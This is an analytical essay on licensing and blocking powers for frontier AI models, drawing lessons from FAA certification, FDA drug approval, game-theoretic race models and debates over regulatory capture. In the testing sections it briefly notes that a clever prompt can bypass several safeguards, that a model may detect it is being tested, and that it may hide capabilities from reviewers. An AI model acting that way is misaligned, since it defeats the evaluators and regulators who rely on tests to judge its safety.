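People often sum up aviation's standard as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers, applies this figure separately to each "failure condition", such as the loss of all flight controls, rather than to crashes as a whole. A condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

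The number comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British officials assumed about one severe accident per million flight hours, and they attributed a tenth of those accidents to faults in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that there were at most 100 ways for the systems to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA's numerical limit on the probability of catastrophic failures rests on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have proved safe in service. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely, and rejects a favorable calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen.

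No manufacturer could prove such a rate by flying. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without one, which would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. If two systems each fail once in 32,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both systems, such as a fire, the rate rises to about once in 32 million hours, which is about 30 times too high. Manufacturers therefore have to look for causes that could disable both systems.

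A frontier model has no parts with known failure rates. Its developer may have several layers of safeguards, but a single clever prompt can sometimes get past more than one. Attackers also look for weak points and exploit them repeatedly, whereas mechanical failures in aircraft parts are not deliberate.

Two lesser-known parts of the FAA's guidance suit AI better. For systems too complex to test in every state, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined way of writing requirements and checking that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure would be worse. For emergency evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead of a probability of failure, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate one. An AI regulator could likewise require strong protection for weights, checks on who opens an account and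 a tested way to withdraw a model, without estimating the probability of an attack.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. Boeing, for example, pays and manages them while they act for the government.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Boeing had given an old design larger engines, which made the aircraft handle differently in some situations, and had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manuals. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down after a false sensor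 reading.

Delegation failed partly because information stayed inside Boeing. Business Jet Traveler reports that, according to a House committee, an authorised representative raised concerns within the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, while federal guidelines were based on a four-second response. The committee called it inexcusable that Boeing had withheld this result, but no rule required the company to share it.

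More government inspectors would not necessarily have prevented the crashes. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). According to Shepardson (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, blamed regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If they were right, a company can complete every required step and still sell a deadly product, which is a worse problem for anyone designing a licence than a company breaking the rules.

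The FAA was also slow to use its power to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after many other countries had done so. The grounding lasted 20 months. By contrast, when a panel blew out of a 737-9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day.

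Congress tightened the FAA's control over manufacturers' representatives in 2020 but did not end delegation. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue the final certificates for some new aircraft, in alternate weeks.

The main AI proposals use outside evaluators, which is better than Boeing's arrangement. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company also could not withhold a bad finding from the government, but disclosure would not help if senior officials ignored the finding.

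### How a drug gets approved

When the US government first began reviewing new drugs before sale, it had something close to a blocking power. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A law passed the next year required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug.

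Under that system, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, delayed the approval of thalidomide. She doubted the evidence and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company gave up seeking approval after doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. According to *Certified Safe*, thalidomide still caused 17 abnormal births in the United States. The company had given it to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug, which did not need approval. A rule that covers only the general release of AI models would similarly miss models that developers share with selected partners.

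Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the government blocked it. Congress then required companies to wait for approval and to prove that a drug works, not only that it is safe. The power to block a drug had worked in the case that led Congress to replace it, but only because one official was stubborn.

Today a drug goes through trials in phases. The numbers of people are typical ones.

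| Stage | Who takes part | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Cells and animals | Is it too toxic to try on people? |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people | What dose can people tolerate? |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? |
| Phase 4 | Patients after approval | Does wider use reveal rarer harms? |

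A company can begin phase 1 if the FDA does not object within 30 days, so the licensing system includes a small blocking power. After the trials, the burden of proof is on the company, and an inconclusive result keeps the drug off the market. The FDA aims to complete its review within 10 months, or six for drugs that may offer a major improvement. For a new active ingredient, that period starts only after a 60-day check of the application. Trials therefore take up most of the seven to eight years that Amodei mentions.

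Since 1992, applicants have paid for much of this work. In the 2025 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. This is safer than letting an AI developer choose and pay its own evaluator, because the fee does not depend on the decision and the company cannot take its application to a more lenient agency.

Withdrawing a drug's approval can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that the company confirm the benefit. The confirming trial failed in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. If a drug poses an "imminent hazard", the health secretary can suspend it at once and hold the hearing afterwards, as happened with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Usually, though, the company withdraws the drug itself because it fears lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

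### The cost of delay and of wrong approvals

A regulator can approve a harmful drug or delay a useful one. Economists and doctors have tried to measure both mistakes and still disagree.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half, and he estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless.

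Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied the faster drug reviews that began when companies started paying fees. They estimated in 2008 that earlier access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. But the estimate of harm covered only drugs that left the market, not those that stayed on sale with new warnings.

One bad approval can harm many people. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck disputed the estimate, which applied risks measured in some groups of patients to everyone who had taken the drug.

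Review deadlines may themselves lead to mistakes. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, though few drugs were withdrawn and the margin of error was very wide. FDA staff challenged the data. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs approved close to a deadline. Of the 222 new treatments they studied, 71 were later withdrawn or received a serious new warning or a safety alert, and half of those problems took more than four years to appear.

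Officials have reason to fear a wrong approval more than a delay, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and the people an earlier approval would have saved usually can't. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, along with a wider range of outcomes. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas a model that helped someone start a pandemic would kill people who had never used it, and withdrawing the model would come too late. This difference justifies more caution about biological risks than the drug studies alone would suggest, but not about every risk a model might pose.

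### When approval works

Approval regulation makes companies produce evidence that only they can easily produce, and it gives buyers a reason to trust new products. It also discourages companies from submitting weak products. Suppose a drug trial costs $100 million and an approved drug earns $500 million. A company that gives its drug a 10 per cent chance of approval expects to earn only $50 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If it put the chance at 40 per cent, it would expect to earn $200 million and would run the trial.

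This last effect is weaker for AI because developers spend most of the money before testing. If Larch has already spent $100 million training Kestrel and testing costs $5 million, it will apply even with a 10 per cent chance of approval. The regulator would then receive applications for almost every model, including bad ones, and each applicant would have a large sum at stake. This is another argument for requiring approval before training, as *Certified Safe* proposes.

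Carpenter also considered AI directly in *An FDA for AI?*, a 2024 paper with Carson Ezell on the pitfalls and plausibility of the idea. *Certified Safe* cites it on how hard it is to list every requirement a model should meet when the risks are so new. The history of aircraft and drugs suggests that approval works best under four conditions, and frontier models meet some of them better than others.

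Licensing requires an agreed measure of harm. In aviation, the measure is deaths, and drug developers state in advance what a trial will measure. For AI, California's thresholds for casualties and damage provide a rough measure, but nobody can say how likely a given model is to cross them. A licence could still require particular safeguards, as the FAA does for evacuation equipment.

Tests also have to predict what happens in use. Drug trials do this fairly well because the patients resemble future patients, though Downing's results show how much they miss. Frontier models are further from meeting this condition than any other. AI tests lack reliable error rates, and a model may detect that it is being tested, which a drug or a wing cannot do.

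An approved product has to stay the same, so a pill made next year should match the one in the trial. AI developers, however, often change models and their safeguards, and even an unchanged model can do more once a customer connects it to new tools. If every change needed a full review, a developer might delay an urgent repair, but if small changes were exempt, they could add up, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX, the twelfth variant of an aircraft certified in 1967. A workable rule would let developers strengthen safeguards immediately but require a new review for changes that increase capability or weaken safeguards.

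Finally, the regulator must be able to check the evidence. The FDA can inspect trial sites and reanalyse the data on individual patients. An AI regulator would need similar access, partly because, as *Certified Safe* warns, a company might report false results or deploy a different model from the one officials approved. Paying for these checks would be easier than hiring enough people who understand the models. About seven models a year have taken the lead in capability since early 2024. A fee of $4.3 million for each would raise about $31 million, three times the annual allocation of the Commerce Department's testing centre. The fee would be small compared with the cost of training each model.

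### Ten months, 30 days and seven weeks

The most obvious difference is that AI develops faster than aircraft and drugs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on a capability index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. Some overtook the previous leader by less than the margin of error, so a stricter count would give somewhat longer leads.

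Suppose Larch's Heron would take the lead on release but has to wait ten months for a drug-style review, while its rivals do not. The wait is about six times the median lead, so Heron would probably be well behind by the time it went on sale. A 30-day review would use up about 60 per cent of a median lead, a substantial loss but one Larch could survive. Companies therefore have good reason to avoid a voluntary review that their rivals can skip.

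If every developer has to wait, however, Larch keeps its place among them. Customers get better models later, and developers the law doesn't cover gain an advantage. If all American models had needed ten months for approval, GPT-5 would have reached the public on 7 June 2026. By Epoch's figures, it scores 150 on the index, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model in general release that day, scores 161. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could have downloaded since April, scores 151. The best approved American model would have been roughly level with it, and no American regulator could have recalled the copies people had downloaded.

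With a 30-day review, GPT-5.5 Pro would have reached the public on 23 May and would still have been the best American model on 7 June. A delay of that length is manageable, and it could be even less disruptive if developers and officials agreed on the tests during training, as the FAA and manufacturers do before a prototype flies. A ten-month review is unworkable for routine releases while models improve at this rate, unless other countries impose something similar.

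Thirty days is enough to repeat a developer's tests and try some new attacks, but probably not to find out whether a model is hiding something. Studies of drug deadlines also suggest that officials in a hurry may approve products they should have questioned. Congress would have to decide whether a model can go on sale on day 31 if the review is unfinished, and whether a request for more evidence stops the clock, as it did for Kelsey.

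## Why developers ask for the power, and the charge of regulatory capture

A delay hurts a company much less when its rivals have to accept the same delay. Developers who ask for a blocking power rely heavily on this point, saying they would like to be more careful but can't be much more careful than everyone else without falling behind. Their critics suspect regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the largest companies and keep smaller ones out, though both explanations could be true.

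### A race between two companies

Suppose Larch has one rival, Sorrel. Each can be careful, which means testing its models thoroughly and accepting delays, or it can race. The table shows what each pair of choices is worth in points, with Larch's score first.

| | Sorrel is careful | Sorrel races |
|---|---|---|
| Larch is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Larch races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Larch gets one point more by racing, whatever Sorrel does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Sorrel is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if Sorrel races. Sorrel is in the same position. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it.

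A law that costs any racing company 2 points changes the choice.

| | Sorrel is careful | Sorrel races |
|---|---|---|
| Larch is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Larch races | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Being careful is now one point better for Larch whatever Sorrel does, so both companies are careful and neither pays the penalty. Even if Larch doesn't care about the public, it has good reason to support a penalty on itself, because the same penalty restrains Sorrel. A company that does care about the public has a second reason to support it.

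The penalty only works if inspectors catch racing more than half the time. If they catch it 40 per cent of the time, a 2-point penalty averages out to a loss of 0.8 points, and racing is still worthwhile.

Companies that compete for years may stay careful without a law. Suppose Larch and Sorrel make this choice every year, and each will race forever if the other races once. Racing then gains Larch one point this year and loses it one point in every later year. Larch does better by staying careful if it values next year's point more than half as much as this year's. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing and expects the competition to continue. A company that thinks automated research could give the winner a permanent lead might race now and not worry about later years.

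Autumn 2026 was a rough example of one company slowing down while another did not. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic postponed training its next model and paused the general release of new frontier models. Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The releases don't show that Google was careless, but they gave customers who wanted the newest model a reason to switch.

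Competition can also push companies towards safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and other companies copy them. This may well help, since VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

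### What the companies could gain

Large companies can also profit from regulation in ways unrelated to safety, most obviously through its cost to smaller competitors. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are fixed costs that a large company can easily absorb and a start-up cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* gives an idea of the scale, reporting that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

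That is $200 million a year. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, so at that rate the contract costs about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. The same contract would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 40 per cent of that revenue. A smaller company would need less evaluation, but some of the work, such as writing a safety framework, takes about as long for one model as for ten.

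Developers may gain more from trust than from any saving on audits. Government rules might reassure investors and business customers that a product is safe. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November, after selling them at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. If a shift in investors' confidence changed that valuation by 1 per cent, the difference would be $15 billion. Amodei's calls for regulation in June and September both came before the listing.

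However, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reports that some investors were worried about a regulatory crackdown by the new Congress. Amodei also published the essay with his most demanding proposals on 30 November, after Anthropic had raised the money, so the listing doesn't explain it very well.

Regulation can also protect a company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally could not sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that had passed the FDA's strictest review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court denied a drug company similar protection for a warning label the FDA had approved. The rulings differed mainly because Congress had written the two laws differently, so a company that expects an approval system has reason to care how the law is drafted.

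Companies that ask for rules early may also get to help write them. In May the White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its planned executive order, according to New York Times reporting cited in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto, 2026). Alberto infers that officials left out most of the industry. A briefing lets a company object before its competitors have seen the text, though it doesn't let the company write the rules. OpenAI has been open about its timing. Chris Lehane ended his September essay calling for binding rules by saying that the "policy window is open, for now" and that OpenAI intended to use it, according to Malone News (2026).

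### Bootleggers, Baptists and meat packers

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government, unlike a company, can forbid others to compete. A few firms that each stand to gain millions will organise to get such a rule, but customers who each lose a few dollars won't organise to stop it. His examples included occupational licences and truck weight limits, which benefited the railways. Townhall adds the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled which airlines could fly and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

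Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why such rules often have sincere supporters too. In his example, Baptists want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers want it because it closes their legal competitors that day. The Baptists argue for the ban publicly while the bootleggers quietly benefit. In AI, safety researchers would be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers, although a developer run by people who fear AI could be both.

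Yandle's theory allows that the Baptists may be right, but it suggests looking at the details of a rule, because that is where the bootleggers get what they want.

The economist Gary Libecap, in a 1992 article on the origins of meat inspection and antitrust law, connected the American inspection law of 1891 with the rise of the big Chicago packers. Refrigerated railway cars let them undercut local butchers across the country, and their rivals spread fears that Chicago beef came from diseased cattle. European governments were also restricting American meat. Federal inspection helped the packers sell their meat by reassuring buyers.

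Congress passed a much stricter law in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public. The historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that the big packers welcomed regulation that also burdened their smaller competitors. The big packers still fought over the terms. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted packers to pay for the inspectors, but the packers wanted the Treasury to keep paying and got their way, according to Malone News's summary of the economist Patrick Newman's account. Their allies in the House also tried to give companies a broad right to challenge inspectors in court, but President Theodore Roosevelt objected and Congress left it out.

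The damage to small packers is less certain than Malone News suggests. The 1906 law applied to meat sold across state lines or abroad, so it did not cover butchers who sold only within one state. The inspectors kept diseased meat off the market. The law helped both the big companies and the public, and the companies' influence showed mainly in who paid for the inspections.

The parallel with AI is awkward for Anthropic, which also wants a right to go to court and has suggested that the government might pay evaluators. But both ideas have good justifications unrelated to Anthropic's profits. Public funding would make evaluators more independent, and judges can stop officials from abusing the power.

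### Sacks's case

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, has made the charge of capture most forcefully. He replied to Amodei's September essay in a post that Townhall (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier by market share, revenue growth and capability. He said that if their unreleased models frighten them, they can slow down, and he would support them in doing so. In his view, they do not need the government's permission, or a suspension of antitrust law so that they can "form a cartel".

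Sacks also thought slowing down was good business, because a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous lawsuits, and because customers wanted predictable models more than slightly stronger ones after the attack on Hugging Face. So he saw no need for an approval process that "supersedes product liability". If the companies agreed to be careful only in return for the regulations they preferred, he wrote, it would look like blackmail.

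He objected to the evaluators too. He called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and asked why it should police competitors that were not even at the frontier. The American Conservative reports that METR gets part of its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

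In August Sacks had attacked the idea of a "FINRA for AI", an industry body under government supervision. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), he said its self-regulation was a "fig leaf" for a new agency that would test and approve models before release. He called this agency a "DMV for AI", where models would wait in a queue. He pointed out that the FAA and FDA take years to approve products, and predicted that China would win. After Amodei's November essay, he added that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of regulation, but that the system would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

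Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, says that Trump is foolish to think no regulation is needed, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to design it.

### How well it holds up

Sacks is right that either company can slow down by itself. No law forbids it, and Anthropic has since done it. Amodei didn't claim otherwise, and wrote in September that companies should set standards voluntarily while Congress worked on a law, according to The Indian Express. Antitrust law makes an agreement between the two companies harder. OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Such protection could help companies warn each other about dangerous models, but it could also help a cartel,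 so Congress would have to define carefully what they may discuss.

The main weakness in Sacks's argument is that a voluntary pact leaves out anyone who doesn't want to join. Suppose there are three companies, and that in a given year a careful company has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a racing company has a 5 per cent chance, each independently of the others.

| Who is careful | Chance of at least one disaster |
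|---|---|
| Nobody | 14.3 per cent |
| The two leaders | 6.9 per cent |
| All three | 3.0 per cent |

The pact between the two leaders provides most of the benefit, which supports Sacks. But the company outside it now causes most of the remaining danger, which everyone faces whether or not they signed. That company might also gain customers while the leaders wait. Dismissing it as too far behind to matter is risky, because positions change quickly. Freedom Bunker reports that in November, two months after Sacks's post, Google said one of its new models ranked first on an index of coding agents, which left the "duopoly" at least open to question.

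A disaster at one company would also hurt the others commercially. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another, because they expected the public to blame all of them for the next accident. AI companies have the same reason to want their least careful competitor under control.

The complaint about METR is fair but limited. The connections are indirect, but an evaluator whose findings can take a product off the market should be beyond suspicion, especially when it examines Anthropic's rivals. This is a good argument for choosing evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund, but a weak one against having evaluators at all.

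Sacks's complaint about queues doesn't apply to Anthropic's June framework or the FRONTIER Act, because neither requires approval before release. It is stronger against Amodei's November capability thresholds, which are closer to a licensing requirement.

### Whom the rules would bind

Capture theory predicts that the rules would burden small competitors most. Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic has answered the charge by pointing to exemptions for smaller developers in laws it supports. The proposed thresholds mostly support Anthropic's answer.

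| Proposal | Companies it would probably bind | A start-up that trains one very large model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluators | Probably the same five | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Every developer above 10^26 FLOP | Bound |
| Amodei's November principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Bound if its model is near the frontier |
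| OpenAI's November memo | None, unless governments adopt it | Not bound |

A business that adapts a small model for its own use would be far below the thresholds of both the framework and the FRONTIER Act, so Sacks's point about custom models doesn't apply to either. VandeHei and Allen give safety advocates' usual reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download and alter them. That reply is correct but inconvenient for the companies, because a law that exempts small models misses some of the danger, while covering them makes the complaint about fixed costs much stronger.

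The exemption also ends just when a new company becomes a serious competitor. If a start-up raised its annual spending on AI research from $950 million to $1.01 billion, Anthropic's framework would apply to it, and it would have to pay for evaluators, risk reports and annual certification. The leading companies already have the staff for this. Congress could phase in the duties, for example by paying for a company's first two years of evaluations. If Anthropic opposed that, its opposition would be decent evidence for Sacks's view.

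### Open-weight and foreign models

An order under the FRONTIER Act could stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, but none of the proposals can do much once the weights are public. American officials also have little power over a developer in China that does no business in the United States. They could forbid American companies to host its model, but anyone could still download it.

Townhall says, without giving a source, that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Epoch AI's scores suggest a longer gap in at least one case. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, scores about the same as GPT-5 and came out roughly eight months after it. That gap fits Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

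These gaps limit what a company could gain from capture. If American rules delayed every leading model by 90 days, a four-month lead would shrink to about one month and an eight-month lead to five. Some customers would then move to free models that the rules don't cover, so the rules would be a poor way to protect Anthropic's profits.

The gap also limits the safety benefit. If a government blocks Heron because the model could help someone make a virus, an open model with the same ability may appear within a year. The block would still give governments several months to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

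Companies that wanted a real monopoly would therefore have to target open models or foreign developers. There is some evidence of this, although it has other explanations. thezvi reports that Amodei supports three measures to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which would slow some of Anthropic's competitors. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he would presumably hold that view even if it didn't benefit Anthropic's business. Townhall describes Meta's open models as the main American target of regulation. A blocking power would be harder on Meta than on Anthropic, because a company that publishes weights can't offer to withdraw the model later.

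### Whether the companies would stay liable

In his November essay, Amodei rejects the trade that Sacks suspects. He argues, as quoted by thezvi, that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. Townhall complained that the September essay had not mentioned product liability, so Sacks had some reason to be suspicious when he wrote. The FRONTIER Act would shield evaluators from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, but it would leave states free to apply their general laws, which should include ordinary negligence claims.

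Amodei writes in his essay that companies should be responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". That is the test for negligence, but American product-liability law sometimes holds a manufacturer responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. If Congress wrote only the negligence test into a statute, developers might end up with less liability than they have now. Amodei says he wants to keep the existing rules, so the phrase is probably a loose description of them.

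Sacks's alternative is to rely on lawsuits. Lawsuits work quite well for harm a company can pay for, such as a cyberattack on a few banks, but badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $500 million. The developer therefore has about a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster, and would take risks that no sensible government would accept.

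### Lobbying and campaign money

The companies have been spending more on federal lobbying. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Rules on releasing new models were among the main lobbying subjects after the June order. From July to September, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI another $1.53 million, while Nvidia spent $2.15 million.

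Those three figures add up to $5.79 million, but a watchdog group, the Project On Government Oversight, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. Either total is small compared with the companies' revenue and not unusual for the industry, since Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News.

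Election spending is much larger, and the industry has funded both sides. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Both figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

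Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Meta separately announced $65 million for state-level contests, according to *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The two sides clashed directly when Alex Bores, who had backed AI regulation as a New York legislator, ran for Congress. A group funded mostly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and he lost.

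If strict rules were an obvious way for leading developers to get rid of competition, more of this money should have gone to candidates who want them. OpenAI called for binding rules in September while its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the biggest donors to a group that prefers lighter ones. The companies say they are independent of these political groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), but Brockman's donations are still a reason to treat OpenAI's request with some caution.

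Capture can also produce weak rules. Leading the Future wants a single national approach to AI. A weak national law that replaced strict state laws would suit large developers well. Anthropic looks better than its rivals here because it opposes replacing strong state laws with a weak federal one.

But after Amodei's November essay appeared, Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what "his own lobbyists have been pushing for", Freedom Bunker reports. The essay does differ from the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress, which allowed a block only for an imminent catastrophe. The difference looks more like a company protecting itself from the government than an attempt to keep out competitors, since a narrow trigger makes every company harder to block.

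### Accepting a power that can hit you

Whether a company should support a blocking power depends on how much it gains when the law also binds its rivals, how much compliance costs, and how often it expects to be blocked itself. In an invented example, a developer called Larch earns $30 million a day from its newest model, about a third of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026. A 30-day block would cost Larch $900 million. Complying with the law costs it $200 million a year. Having its rivals bound by the same law is worth $400 million a year, because Larch can then take time over safety without losing customers to them.

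Before June, Larch assumes that nobody can block it without a new law. It estimates a 15 per cent chance of a block each year under a law that lets officials act alone, for an expected cost of $135 million. If officials need a court order first, the chance falls to 10 per cent and the expected cost to $90 million.

Then the government takes a rival's models offline under an existing law. Larch now thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that officials acting alone would block it, whether or not Congress passes anything, which amounts to an expected loss of $270 million a year. Larch assumes that a new law would replace the old power, and it trusts the courts as much as before. The table shows Larch's net gain or loss in millions of dollars a year.

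| | Before June | After June |
|---|---|---|
| No new law | 0 | −270 |
| Law that lets officials act alone | +65 | −70 |
| Law that requires a court order | +110 | +110 |

The court requirement was worth $45 million a year to Larch before June and is now worth $180 million. A law with that requirement is now $380 million better for Larch than no law, up from $110 million. Even a law that lets officials act alone is $200 million better than no law, up from $65 million, because Larch can no longer choose to be left alone.

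These results depend on the new law replacing the old power. If officials could still use export controls, Larch would lose a further $270 million a year, and even the law with a court requirement would leave it $160 million worse off than it was before June. A clause that stops officials from using other powers is therefore worth more to Larch than the court requirement.

The example leaves out the effect on a company's market value, which could easily be larger than lost sales if the company is about to go public. It also treats the gain from binding rivals as known, although that is the hardest number to estimate. A company that expected to lose no customers by being careful would gain almost nothing from binding its rivals.

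Anthropic asked for a blocking power in a framework it published two days before the June order, so the order can't have prompted that request, though it may have influenced what the company asked for later. In June, court enforcement was one of several options. The October draft required a court order, added the word "imminent" and barred other agencies from suspending models. Amodei's November plan was much broader, but it still had regulators follow a clear procedure, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

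A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals might also expect the government to block mostly its rivals' models. But the June order applied to Anthropic, even though other companies' models could reportedly do the same things. That matters for safety as well as for Anthropic, because a penalty encourages care only if it falls mainly on companies that race. If officials in the game take 2 points from Larch whatever it does, and Sorrel is careful, Larch gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful, so it still races. A 2-point penalty works only if a racing company's chance of being punished is more than 50 percentage points higher than a careful company's. Rules about evidence and court review help maintain that difference, so the public has a reason to want them even if it doesn't care what happens to Anthropic.
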